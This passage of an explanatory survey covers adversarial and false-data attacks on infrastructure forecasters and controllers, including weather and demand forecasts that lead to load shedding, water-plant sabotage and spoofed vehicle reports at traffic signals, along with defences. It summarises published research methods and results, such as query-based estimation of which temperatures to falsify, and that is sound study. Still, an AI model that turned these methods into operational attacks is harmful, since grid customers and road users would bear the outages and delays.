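The training data is another weak point. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested eleven detectors on data from SWaT, a water treatment plant built for research, after contaminating their training data. Detectors that did well with clean training data were not necessarily robust to contamination, so a utility that picks the detector with the best published score could get one that is easy to poison.

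Attackers can also target water treatment, which C-Town's levels and flows do not cover. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attack on the equipment that adds fluoride to drinking water. The attacker alters both the commands to the equipment and the readings that come back, so the fluoride level changes while the controller still receives normal readings. The study also reviewed real incidents and found that manual intervention had so far prevented contamination. Staff can check for this kind of attack by testing a hand-collected water sample in a laboratory, since the result does not depend on the plant's sensors or network.

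## Altered weather data and the electricity demand forecast

The attacks on grids and water systems described so far falsify an operator's own readings. Grid operators also depend on outside data, especially weather forecasts, because people use more electricity when it is very cold or very hot. An attacker could cause an operator to run too few power stations by making the forecast too mild, without tampering with any grid equipment.

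### From a weather station to a power station

Weather services collect observations from ground stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. They merge these into a single description of the atmosphere on a regular grid of points, and a weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change. The grid operator forecasts demand from the predicted temperatures, recent demand, the hour and the day of the week. The operator then decides, usually a day ahead, which generators to run, a step called unit commitment. On the day, the operator adjusts the output of the running generators to match actual demand, which is called dispatch.

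A false forecast does most of its harm at unit commitment, because that decision is hard to reverse. A large power station can take many hours to start, and dispatch can draw only on generators already running or able to start quickly. Operators therefore commit some extra generation, called the reserve, to allow for forecast errors. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays for generators it does not need. If the forecast is too low by more than the reserve, the operator has to find power elsewhere or shed load.

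### How an attacker chooses the false temperatures

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, described the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let *f* be the demand forecaster, *X* its true inputs and *X̃* the altered ones. The attacker changes only the temperatures, and chooses them to

minimise *γf*(*X̃*), subject to |*X̃* − *X*| ≤ *ε* for every temperature

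The attacker sets *γ* to 1 to push the forecast as low as possible, or to −1 to push it as high as possible. No single temperature may change by more than *ε*, which keeps the false data looking plausible. As in any evasion attack, the attacker makes the error large by changing the model's input and leaves the model itself alone.

Small changes can add up to a large error if they all move the forecast in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster uses ten temperatures from different cities and hours. Raising any of the first five by 1°F raises the forecast by 25 MW, and raising any of the other five by 1°F lowers it by 25 MW. If all ten temperatures are 4°F too high, the effects cancel. But an attacker who lowers the first five by 4°F and raises the other five by 4°F reduces the forecast by 10 × 4 × 25 = 1,000 MW.

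The attacker therefore needs to know which way each temperature moves the forecast. The researchers tested two ways of finding out without seeing inside the model. In one, the attacker trains a surrogate model on past demand and weather, and works out the changes on that. In the other, the attacker sends queries to the real forecaster, raising one temperature by a small amount *δ* and then lowering it by the same amount. The slope is approximately

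(forecast with the temperature raised − forecast with it lowered) / 2*δ*

If the two forecasts are 8,997.5 and 9,002.5 MW, and *δ* is 0.1°F, the slope is −25 MW per degree, so raising that temperature lowers the forecast. A neural network's slopes change with its inputs, so the attacker changes all the temperatures slightly and then measures the slopes again. Some companies sell demand forecasts as an online service, which could give an attacker a way to query the model. A model that an operator runs on its own internal network would be much harder to query.

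### The Swiss test

The researchers used hourly Swiss electricity demand from January 2015 to May 2017, with day-ahead weather forecasts for cities including Zurich and Basel. They trained three neural networks on 80 percent of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. The first, a feed-forward network, takes in all its inputs at once. The second, a recurrent network, reads them hour by hour. The third, an LSTM, is a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer.

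The table gives each network's average error as a percentage of actual demand. The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F, or about 2.2°C.

| Forecaster | True weather data | Attack using a surrogate | Attack using queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even changes of 1°F to the temperature data moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. Swiss demand was typically between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Calculating the false temperatures took less than a second on a laptop.

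The surrogate in the test learned from the same data as the target, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. They also assumed that the attacker knew which type of network the operator used and could already alter the weather data on its way to the forecaster. This data usually comes from outside companies, often without the signatures that would reveal a change.

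The team then used the false forecasts to run a simulated power system for ten weeks. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down, the system had to shed load on 19 of the 70 days (27 percent) with the surrogate attack and 22 days (31 percent) with the query attack. On more than 85 percent of days, the committed generators could not raise their output as fast as demand rose. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator switched off on a day when demand rose more than 1,000 MW above the forecast.

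Raising the forecasts did less harm, because it only led the operator to start generators it did not need. With larger temperature changes, the extra cost on some days equaled the cost of four or five hours of normal operation, which is about $72,000 an hour.

### A shortfall of 760 megawatts

Suppose demand will reach 9,000 MW tomorrow evening, but an attacker has lowered the forecast to 8,000 MW. The operator adds a 3 percent reserve of 240 MW and commits generators that can supply 8,240 MW. That evening, the operator is 760 MW short and must shed that much load unless fast-starting plants or imports fill the gap. The country may have enough generating capacity, as the simulated Swiss system did with 11,900 MW, but a power station that is off and takes ten hours to start cannot help in time.

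The reserve covers ordinary forecast errors. If a forecast were 1.6 percent too low, at 8,856 MW, the operator would commit about 9,122 MW including the reserve, which is enough for the 9,000 MW of demand. The reserve is too small when the forecast falls below 9,000 ÷ 1.03, or about 8,738 MW, which is 2.9 percent too low. The average errors under attack in the Swiss test were at least three times as large.

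Even so, the simulated system shed load on fewer than a third of days. One likely reason is that generators come in large units, so the committed capacity usually exceeds the minimum. Demand is also near its daily peak for only a few hours, and the same generators have spare capacity the rest of the time.

These results are now seven years old and came from a very simple model, with seven generators and no limits on what the power lines could carry. The operator chose which generators to run the day before and could not change that choice during the day. Switzerland has hydroelectric plants that can start within minutes and strong connections to its neighbours. In the example, 500 MW from hydroelectric plants and 260 MW of imports would close the gap. The 27 and 31 percent figures are therefore best read as how often the day-ahead schedule fell short, and customers would lose power less often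 than that.

Line limits, however, can make an attack more harmful. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) included them in a second study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, which used the Swiss demand data on standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses. The attacker in this study could falsify the demand forecast for individual places. Both grids had more than 1.5 times the generating capacity needed at the yearly peak, and they never shed load when the forecasts were unaltered.

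On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who knew the network and could change temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single place was enough on more than 40 days. The attacker looked for lines and generators that were already close to their limits and falsified the demand forecast nearby. Running generators with spare capacity cannot meet extra demand if the line connecting them to it is full. In a one-day example on the 118-bus grid, false forecasts at five or ten places led the operator to switch off several generators, which overloaded lines and caused load shedding. As in the first study, the simulated operator could not start more generators during the day.

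### Creating and hiding extreme weather

The attacker in the Swiss test altered the weather forecast after a weather service had produced it. Someone who corrupted the forecast while it was being produced could mislead every grid operator that used it. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tested this kind of attack on GenCast, a Google weather model trained on past weather that does not calculate the physics directly.

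GenCast takes in two descriptions of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses that prediction to produce the one after. In the version tested, each description had 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values. The attacker calculated small changes to these values that would make GenCast predict a false extreme event at a chosen place two days later. GenCast refines each prediction from random noise in 40 steps. Tracing the effect of every change through all 40 would take too much computing, so the attacker approximated the process with two steps.

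The researchers chose 100 places from the world's 1,000 largest population centres and a random time in 2022 for each. They counted a forecast as extreme if it departed from normal weather by more than a threshold based on the most unusual 1 percent of past events. They measured the attacker's changes against the background error, which is the usual difference between a short-range forecast and the merged observations that replace it. On average, adding noise of about 0.08 percent of that error was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05 percent was enough for extreme rain. At 0.25 percent, the highest level allowed, the attack raised predicted temperatures by an average of 24.6°C.

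The paper's abstract describes this as changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the limit applied to the size of the changes, not their number. The attacker could alter values all over the world, each by far less than its normal uncertainty.

Such small changes are very hard to detect. A statistical test that checks for more noise than usual caught 3.07 percent of the attacks on wind, 2.96 percent of those on temperature and 0.20 percent of those on rain. The test was given the exact amount of noise to expect, which no real weather service knows.

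Imgrund and colleagues also hid real events. Changes made two and a half days before the peak of the 2006 European heat wave removed it from the forecast, even in areas next to the target region. A hidden heat wave is more dangerous to a grid than an invented one, because the operator would not expect the extra air conditioning demand and could commit too few generators. However, the altered forecast showed 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would probably notice. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

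This was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker had a complete copy of the model. That is realistic for many leading weather models, because their developers publish them. Attacking an unpublished model by trial and error would be much harder. If the model runs once every 12 hours, 1,000 attempts would take about 500 days.

A greater weakness of the study is that the researchers altered the merged observations directly, rather than the data from a satellite. A real attacker might control one satellite's data, which the weather service would check and then combine with data from many other sources. To allow for this, the researchers estimated that an average satellite accounts for more than 1 percent of the observation error, since about 100 satellites contribute to the European forecasting centre's system, and they set the attacker's limit well below that. But they did not pass false satellite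 data through the merging process to see whether the necessary pattern would survive. Models that forecast directly from raw observations are being developed, and with these an attacker would not have to get the pattern through the merging process.

### Altered temperature fields and cyclone tracks

Other studies from late 2025 found similar weaknesses in other weather models, with clearer limits on what an attacker could do. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked the FourCastNet model, also using a complete copy of it. They tried to make its forecast for the next day resemble the weather expected in five days. Changing only the surface temperature, one of the model's 20 variables, moved the forecast close to that target.

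FourCastNet tolerates a certain amount of random noise, and the attack's changes were only 57 percent as large in total. But the noise was spread over all 20 variables and the attack altered only one, so the changes to the altered values were on average about two and a half times as large as the noise. The attack still shows that a model can tolerate random errors and yet be vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones. Random errors tend to cancel out, as the ten temperatures in the earlier example did until someone picked their directions. When Arif and colleagues changed temperatures only over South America, the forecast for that region shifted but did not reach the target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions.

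In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) traced false data through two programs. GraphCast, another weather model from Google, produced a forecast, and TempestExtremes then used rules written by experts to find tropical cyclones in it. The attacker altered GraphCast's input so that TempestExtremes would report a false cyclone track. TempestExtremes contains no learned model and worked as designed, but the forecast it received was wrong.

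In tests on ten major cyclones, 64.7 percent of the false tracks were successful, meaning that at least half of the track's points were within 2 degrees (about 220 kilometres) of the target. The attack worked best when the false track was close to the original. It could move Hurricane Zeta's forecast track by an average of 240 kilometres, but not by 755. It could also make the storm disappear from the forecast. The attack needed changes of up to three standard deviations, much larger than those in the attack on GenCast.

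Those larger changes were easier to detect. At one alarm setting, a detector trained only on normal data caught 30 percent of the attacks. After the researchers adjusted it using examples of the attack, it caught 80 percent with no false alarms. At a stricter setting, neither version caught any. The test included only ten storms, and the detector might do worse against an attack it had no examples of.

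People have interfered with real weather data too. Deng and colleagues mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. An intrusion at NOAA, the US weather agency, disrupted satellite data in 2014. Neither incident is known to have affected a power grid. One thermometer has little influence on a global forecast, but could matter more to a demand forecaster that takes temperatures directly from the local airport.

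### Restoring power after an outage

Forecast errors are harder to absorb when a network is recovering from a blackout. The operator reconnects customers in stages and has to predict how much demand each stage will add. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated this on a local network of 123 nodes that faults had split into four microgrids, each able to run on its own power sources.

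The demand forecasters used 72 hours of data. The attack changed only the weather entries that most influenced the forecast. The researchers then checked whether the restoration plan would work with the true demand.

| Microgrid | Fewest altered entries that caused a failure | Stage that failed | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
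| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

A standard attack that changed 72 entries had about the same effect on microgrids 2 and 4, and did not harm microgrid 3. Which entries the attacker changed mattered more than how many.

The forecast errors were small. In the first stage at microgrid 4, demand was 21 kilowatts (kW) above the false forecast, and the local supply could adjust. In the second stage, demand was 22 kW above the forecast of 2,822 kW, an error of less than 1 percent, and the plan failed. The equipment that balanced supply and demand could set its output freely in the first stage, but after that the simulation limited how much its output could change between stages. The other power sources had to keep to their planned output.

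An operator who saw this happening might connect fewer customers or change the plan. The simulation allowed neither, so the 81 percent figure is a worst case. But a microgrid cut off from its neighbours cannot import power, so it has fewer ways than a national grid to make up for a bad forecast. Chao and colleagues suggest using the other power sources more heavily in the early stages to leave the balancing equipment more room to adjust later.

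### Factories that follow the electricity price

A large forecast error is not always harmful. Some factories save money by running their machines when electricity is cheap, which is called demand response, and they plan production using a forecast of the next day's prices. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked such a forecast for the German market. The attacker had a copy of the forecasting model and could alter its inputs, which included forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power.

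One attack was designed to maximize the error in the price forecast, and another to invert the forecast so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first caused errors two to three times as large as the second but cost the factories less.

Suppose electricity costs €40, €60 and €110 per megawatt-hour in three successive hours, and a factory has to run for two of them. With an accurate forecast, it chooses the first two and pays €100 for each megawatt it uses. If an attacker adds €30 to every predicted price, the forecast is badly wrong, but the first two hours still look cheapest, so the factory does not change its plan. If the attacker instead changes the predicted prices to €100, €80 and €30, the factory runs in the last two hours and pays €170 per megawatt.

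Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could easily notice input changes larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Below that level, factories kept about 90 percent of the savings from demand response. In simulations of four industrial processes in November 2024, the largest extra cost at that level was €40,900, for a plant that makes hydrogen from water and had saved €896,000 that month. Changes five times as large eliminated most of that plant's savings and left a simulated aluminium plant worse off than if it had ignored prices. An attacker would find it harder to do damage in summer, because solar power makes midday prices so reliably low that the attack could not reverse the pattern.

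The study measured the factories' costs, not the effect on the grid. If many factories followed the same false forecast, they could all use more electricity at the same expensive hour, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

A false demand forecast can cause harm even when it is wrong by the same amount in every hour. Subtracting 1,000 MW from each hour can leave the operator without enough generators, whereas adding €30 to every price leaves a factory's plan unchanged.

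### How much of the chain researchers have tested

None of these studies follows false data all the way from altered observations to the choice of generators.

| Study | What the attacker altered | Final result measured |
|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | Merged observations | Weather forecast |
| Arif and colleagues | Merged observations | Weather forecast |
| Deng and colleagues | Merged observations | Cyclone track |
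| Chen and colleagues, Swiss test | Temperatures sent to the demand forecaster | Load shedding |
| Chen and colleagues, test grids | Temperatures sent to the demand forecaster | Load shedding and overloaded lines |
| Chao and colleagues | Weather data sent to the demand forecaster | Demand left without power |
| Kortmann and Cramer | Inputs to a price forecast | Factories' electricity costs |

The weather results cannot simply be joined to the Swiss ones, because none of these studies tested whether altered observations could make a weather model produce the pattern of temperature changes that a demand forecaster is most sensitive to. The changes in the GenCast attack were large enough, at much more than 4°F. But the attacks on demand forecasters also rely on a precise pattern, with some temperatures raised and others lowered in particular cities and hours. Weather models, however, produce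 smooth patterns in which neighbouring places usually warm and cool together.

An attacker could instead make a whole country look warmer on a winter day. The demand forecaster would respond correctly to the false weather, so the attacker would not need to know anything about the forecaster. But the false change would have to be larger. If each degree Fahrenheit of warming across the country reduced demand by 50 MW, lowering the forecast by 1,000 MW would take a false warming of 20°F (about 11°C). GenCast's forecasts moved by more than that in the tests, but such a large error would be easy to notice a day ahead.

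### Using several providers and later forecasts

An operator can reduce the harm from an attack on one weather provider by using several. Suppose three providers forecast 30, 31 and 32°F for a city, and an attacker raises the 31°F forecast to 35°F. The average rises by only 1.3°F, from 31 to 32.3. The median, or middle value, rises by 1°F to 32.

That difference could determine whether the operator has to shed load. In the earlier example with ten temperatures, changes of 4°F lowered the demand forecast from 9,000 to 8,000 MW. If the operator averaged three providers that differed by a degree in this way, the forecast would fall by 333 MW to 8,667 MW. With the 3 percent reserve, the operator would commit 8,927 MW and be 73 MW short. With the median, the forecast would fall by only 250 MW, and the operator would commit just over 9,012 MW, which is enough to meet demand.

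Using several providers, as Britain's system operator has begun to do, should help against someone who alters one company's data on its way to the operator. It offers less protection against false observations, because different weather services use many of the same satellites and may run the same published models, so their forecasts could agree and all be wrong.

A weather service could also compare its AI model's forecast with that of a conventional physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues considered doing this whenever the AI model predicts an extreme event. This check might expose an invented heat wave but would miss a hidden one, because the forecast would show no extreme event to trigger it. Comparing every forecast would avoid that gap, but a disagreement would not prove an attack, because AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier and more accurately than conventional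 ones.

Weather services keep producing new forecasts from new observations, so if an attacker alters the data only once, the false prediction may disappear before anyone acts on it. To affect the generator schedule, the attacker has to keep the forecast wrong until the operator commits generators, and perhaps for longer if the operator can still change the schedule.

The operator can also start to see the error on the day by comparing actual demand with the forecast. If demand at noon is 800 MW above the forecast, the operator can start a gas plant that needs four hours and have it ready for the evening peak. A plant that needs a day to start would be too late, so the outcome depends on how much fast-starting capacity the operator has available.

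## Fake vehicle reports at traffic lights

Some traffic signals rely on reports from passing vehicles. An attacker who makes a car or phone report a false position and speed can take green time away from other drivers without tampering with the signal itself. The reports come from strangers, and there are only seconds to catch a false one, whereas a grid operator who receives a false weather forecast may have hours.

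### From a vehicle's report to a green light

A connected vehicle carries a radio that broadcasts its position, speed and heading about ten times a second. A roadside unit at the junction receives these messages from up to about 300 metres away. It works out which lane each vehicle is in and estimates when the vehicle will reach the stop line by dividing its distance by its speed. A car 150 metres away travelling at 15 metres a second should arrive in ten seconds.

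The controller uses these estimates to divide green time among the junction's phases. A phase is a movement with its own signal, such as northbound left turns, and a typical large US junction has eight. Each phase has a minimum and a maximum green time. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, explain that separate hardware in the roadside cabinet enforces these limits and stops conflicting phases from being green together. False vehicle reports cannot override this hardware, so an attack directly causes delay, not collisions.

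Many US junctions can already receive such reports. Georgia has more than 1,200 signalised junctions with connected-vehicle technology, according to METRO Magazine. ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* describes a project in Maricopa County, Arizona, to equip 750 junctions and about 400 emergency, freight and transit vehicles.

Many of these projects give priority to a few public vehicles instead of timing the whole junction from every car's reports. In Fulton County, Georgia, two school buses made 40 percent fewer stops once 62 junctions gave them priority, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communications*. Mass Transit's *VA* describes a plan in Richmond, Virginia, to let fire trucks change signals using their GPS positions by next spring.

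AI-controlled signals are also spreading, but they do not necessarily use vehicle reports. Israel has them at 170 junctions, according to the news site Walla. Bucharest has funding for an AI-based system at 92 junctions that will use data from cameras and road sensors (Marica, *Bucharest secures RON 85 mln in EU funding for smart traffic lights*).

### Phantom cyclists in the Netherlands

In 2020, two Dutch security researchers showed that real traffic lights would respond to cyclists who did not exist. Ten municipalities had installed signals that gave cyclists an earlier green when a phone app reported that they were approaching. Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future*, the researchers' own account, explains that the service behind the app did not check who had sent a report and could not tell one cyclist from another. The researchers could therefore send false reports from anywhere,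 and the cyclists' light would turn green sooner, or at once if the junction was empty.

The safety hardware worked as intended, so cars had a red light whenever the phantom cyclists had a green one. Zolder compares the effect to someone constantly pressing the crossing button. An attacker could have caused this nuisance across a whole city by faking cyclists at many junctions at once, although the researchers did not try it. DutchNews' *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) reports that the operators took the apps offline to improve them. Neither account mentions a learned model.

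The apps sent data without securing it. The standard for these messages supports signatures, but according to Zolder the developers had not used them or had used them incorrectly. Signatures would have blocked fake reports from strangers, but not from someone with a registered device.

### One false car at an I-SIG junction

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) tested that second kind of attacker in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. Their target was the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6 percent at real junctions in Arizona and California. Delay here is the extra time a vehicle takes compared with driving through at the speed limit without stopping.

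The attacker in the study used one vehicle, which could be parked at a nearby petrol station, to send correctly signed messages with a false position and speed.

I-SIG used an optimiser, a program that compares possible signal timings and picks the one with the least total delay. When some vehicles had no radio, it also used an estimator that filled in the missing vehicles by fixed rules. I-SIG contained no learned model, so the attack was false data injection but not evasion.

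The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. For each, they tried every false arrival time from 0 to 130 seconds in each of the eight phases and kept the most damaging one. On average, that one false report raised total delay by 68.1 percent. I-SIG alone cuts delay by 26.6 percent, so a junction with 100 hours of delay without I-SIG would have about 73.4 hours with it and about 123.4 hours under attack. These totals are approximate because the two percentages come from different tests.

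A real attacker would have only about five seconds to choose a false report, which is not enough time to try more than a thousand. But the most effective reports followed a pattern, and trying about four was enough to raise delay by 68.0 percent.

### The last vehicle advantage

A junction typically has more than 100 vehicles nearby, so one car should have little effect on an optimiser that minimises their total delay. Researchers found that the most damaging false car was nearly always one that would arrive very late.

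Suppose the last real car on the main road will arrive in 12 seconds, and ten cars are waiting on the side road. The attacker reports another car on the main road that will arrive in 35 seconds. Holding the green for it keeps the ten cars waiting for 23 more seconds, which adds 230 seconds of delay in total. A good optimiser would instead make the reported car wait for the next green, because that would delay only one car, by perhaps 40 seconds.

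By default, I-SIG planned only two stages ahead, one for the main road and one for the side road, so each phase appeared in the plan once. The optimiser first selected the plans that left the fewest vehicles unserved, then compared delays only among those. It held the green for the false car because the plan contained no later chance to serve it. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

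The developers chose the short plan because I-SIG had to finish its calculation within the minimum green time, usually 5 to 7 seconds. Planning three stages took more than three seconds on the roadside computer, which left too little time for everything else. In normal traffic, the short plan caused only 6.5 percent more delay than a five-stage plan. But the most damaging false car increased total delay by 68.1 percent with the short plan, compared with 11.5 percent with five stages.

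The attack always stayed within the minimum and maximum green times. Those limits cap how long a false car can delay other drivers in one stage, but the attacker can send another false report in the next stage.

### How false queues blocked whole approaches

Longer plans would solve the problem only if nearly every vehicle had a radio. I-SIG's designers expected that to take 25 to 30 years and included the estimator for use until then. In each lane, the estimator finds the stopped connected vehicle farthest from the stop line and fills the lane up to that point with assumed vehicles, one every 6.56 metres. If an attacker reports a stopped car 200 metres back in an empty lane, the estimator calculates a queue of about 30 cars.

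Chen and colleagues tested both attacks in hour-long simulations of a real junction, using traffic counts from a video they had filmed there. The table gives the increase in total delay.

| Vehicles with radios | Two-stage plan, false late car | Five-stage plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% (false arrival) |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% (false queue) |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% (false queue) |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% (false queue) |

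A faster roadside computer would help once all vehicles were connected, but before then it could increase the delay an attack causes. With a five-stage plan, the controller may postpone some cars to reduce total delay later. The attacker can then report another false queue to make the controller postpone the same cars again, so the delay accumulates.

Left-turn lanes are short, and their queues eventually spilled into the straight-ahead lanes, where turning cars blocked cars going straight. The controller then counted more than 80 vehicles in the straight-ahead lanes, some real and some fake, and gave the left turn only its minimum green time, even though the left-turn queue was the one it most needed to clear.

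At least one approach became blocked in every simulated run with false queues. In one run, the blockage began after about 19 minutes, cleared ten minutes later and returned within a minute. From then on, about 22 percent of vehicles on that approach took more than seven minutes to make a half-minute trip. The simulated drivers could not turn around or choose another road.

The attacker had an advantage in knowing I-SIG's code, which was public. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the code. This attacker trained a surrogate model on the vehicle reports and signal timings that anyone nearby could receive. The surrogate was accurate enough that delay rose by only 1.5 percent when the researchers let it run the lights. When the attacker used it to choose one false car at a time, delay rose by 19 percent, and adding up to ten false cars raised delay by 23 percent.

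Those increases are smaller than 68 percent, but knowing the code does not explain all of the difference. Huang and colleagues simulated a different junction, and their attacker tried to change the signal timings as much as possible, which is not quite the same as causing the most delay.

In a later, more realistic test, some of the same researchers sent false reports over a real radio network, although the traffic was still virtual (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles*).

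### Checking reports against roadside cameras

I-SIG had no independent evidence that a reported car existed. Chen and colleagues suggested using sensors that the road authority controls, such as the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines. Shen, Wan and colleagues tested a version that uses cameras in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*.

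A traffic camera can track vehicles out to about 100 metres, but the radio accepts reports from as far as 300 metres, so an attacker can place the false car beyond the camera's view. To check reports from beyond the camera's range, the detector uses a rule about how drivers follow one another. It starts from the vehicles the camera can see, estimates where each vehicle behind them should be in turn, and scores each report by how far it departs from the estimate.

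Real drivers also break the rule, for example when they change lanes, so the detector also reruns the signal calculation without each of the five most suspicious vehicles in turn. If removing one vehicle greatly reduces the total delay, the detector flags that vehicle.

In simulation, the detector caught every attack with no false alarms when all vehicles had radios. With fewer connected vehicles, it caught at least 95 percent of attacks but raised false alarms on up to 7 percent of the signal plans made in normal traffic. I-SIG made roughly 70 to 140 plans in each run of a little over an hour, so a 7 percent rate could mean five to ten false alarms per run. This is tolerable if the controller ignores the suspicious vehicle for one cycle, but not if each alarm cancels a driver's certificate. Reducing false alarms to 1 percent lowered the detection rate to about 70 percent when a quarter of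 vehicles had radios.

The detector tolerated errors in the camera's measurements up to three times their normal size, but the attackers in the test did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could choose a false position closer to where the rule expects a car to be, though this would probably cause less delay.

### A learned controller in Cologne

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, tested a controller that was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to run a simulated copy of a real junction in Cologne. For each of eight lanes, it received the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time. Every ten seconds, it chose one of eight sets of traffic movements that could safely have a green light together. Training rewarded it for reducing queues and waits.

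The attacker could only add false vehicles to the reports, and only on one approach. The main tests allowed up to ten in each of that approach's two lanes. The table gives the average wait across the junction.

| What the attacker did | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 s |
| Added a random number of vehicles | 9.8 s |
| Used a surrogate model to choose the number | 15.4–16.4 s |
| Always reported the largest allowed queue | 17.5 s |
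| Used full knowledge of the controller, within the same limits | 17.0 s |
| Used full knowledge and altered any report, up or down | 56.4 s |

The two full-knowledge results and the upper figure for the surrogate come from a separate set of simulations, so differences of a second or two mean little.

The surrogate, trained on the signals and the queues on its own approach, predicted the controller's choices with 79 percent accuracy. A surrogate trained on data from every approach reached 99 percent, but the attack based on it raised the average wait only to 16.7 seconds. The extra accuracy hardly helped because the best attack was obvious. The controller gives longer queues more green time, so an attacker who can only add vehicles should add as many as possible. Adding a random number of vehicles had less effect because the number was often below the limit.

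The surrogate attack raised the average wait for drivers on the other three approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The attacker's share of green time rose from 46 to 66 percent. Someone could therefore use the same attack to shorten their own trip.

### Whether the fault lies in the reports or the controller

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the reporting channel. An attacker who knew nothing about the neural network did as much damage as one who could read all of its internal values, so keeping the network secret would not protect the junction. The result also held for five newly trained controllers, so it did not depend on one badly trained network. The surrogate attack raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Waits grew under all five, but by less than under the controller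 in the table, whose results are therefore towards the severe end.

The 56-second result supports the same conclusion. The attacker in that case could hide real queues and invent false ones on every approach. A single roadside attacker could not do this, but someone who had taken over the unit that collects all the reports might. Controlling more of the data more than tripled the wait, while knowing about the controller made almost no difference.

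The controller's design still matters. When all vehicles were connected, the damage from the same kind of false report fell from 68.1 percent when I-SIG planned two stages to 11.5 percent when it planned five. Saleh and colleagues did not test a controller trained to expect false reports, so their study does not rule out a similar improvement from such training.

The attacker in Saleh and colleagues' study also needed more access than a single car provides. The controller received one combined report for each approach to the intersection, and the attacker controlled that report by either compromising the device that compiled it or inventing several vehicles with separate identities. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated car could pose as ten.

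The learned controller remained useful under attack. Drivers waited an average of 17.5 seconds when the attacker reported the largest queue, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable at the same junction. The junction performed worse than it did under the timetable only when the attacker could alter every report. This comparison is less reassuring for a city whose existing timetable is well tuned.

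The study suggests, but does not test, a simple defence in which the controller checks whether reported queues are physically plausible. If, for example, cars can join a lane no faster than one every two seconds, a queue can grow by at most five cars in ten seconds, so the controller could reject a sudden increase of ten. An attacker could stay within this limit by adding one false car every few seconds. The false queue would be harder to maintain once the light turned green, because real cars would drive away and a detector at the stop line would count them. If a reported queue of ten received 20 seconds of green and only two cars crossed the line, there would be good reason for the controller to discount the next report.

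### How far the delay travels

False reports at one junction can affect a second when the queue from the first reaches it, as a 2018 simulation of six consecutive junctions on Plymouth Road in Ann Arbor, Michigan, shows. The simulated signals used an older method that extends a green light while cars keep arriving at the stop line. The attacker falsified data from the stop-line detectors and could hide cars as well as add them.

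The most damaging attack on a single movement hid westbound cars from the signal at the second junction. The signal detected little traffic, so it always ended the westbound green at its minimum length. The queue grew back to the third junction, where westbound cars had a green light but no room to move forward. The signal there detected the waiting cars and kept extending their green, which delayed the side streets too. The queue then reached the fourth and fifth junctions in the same way. The attacker had altered data at only one junction and the signals exchanged no messages, so the delay spread only through the queue of cars.

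The harm an attack did depended heavily on its location. The researchers tried 87,440 combinations of up to four traffic movements and found a few critical places where the harm was greatest. A city could use the same method to decide which junctions to protect first.

At a single invented junction in the same study, the worst of 80 attacks increased total delay to about six times normal, but the least effective reduced it by 5 percent. That attack hid cars in the quiet left-turn lanes, so the signal ended their green lights early and gave the time to busier movements. An attacker who guesses may accidentally improve the timing, because the old method was not optimal.

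An optimising controller at the same junction was less affected by attacks. It used data from the whole length of each approach and could plan as many stages as it needed. The worst of 30 attacks raised its delay by 34 percent. This fits the finding that I-SIG's short plan, rather than optimisation itself, gave the last vehicle its advantage.

### False data in route guidance

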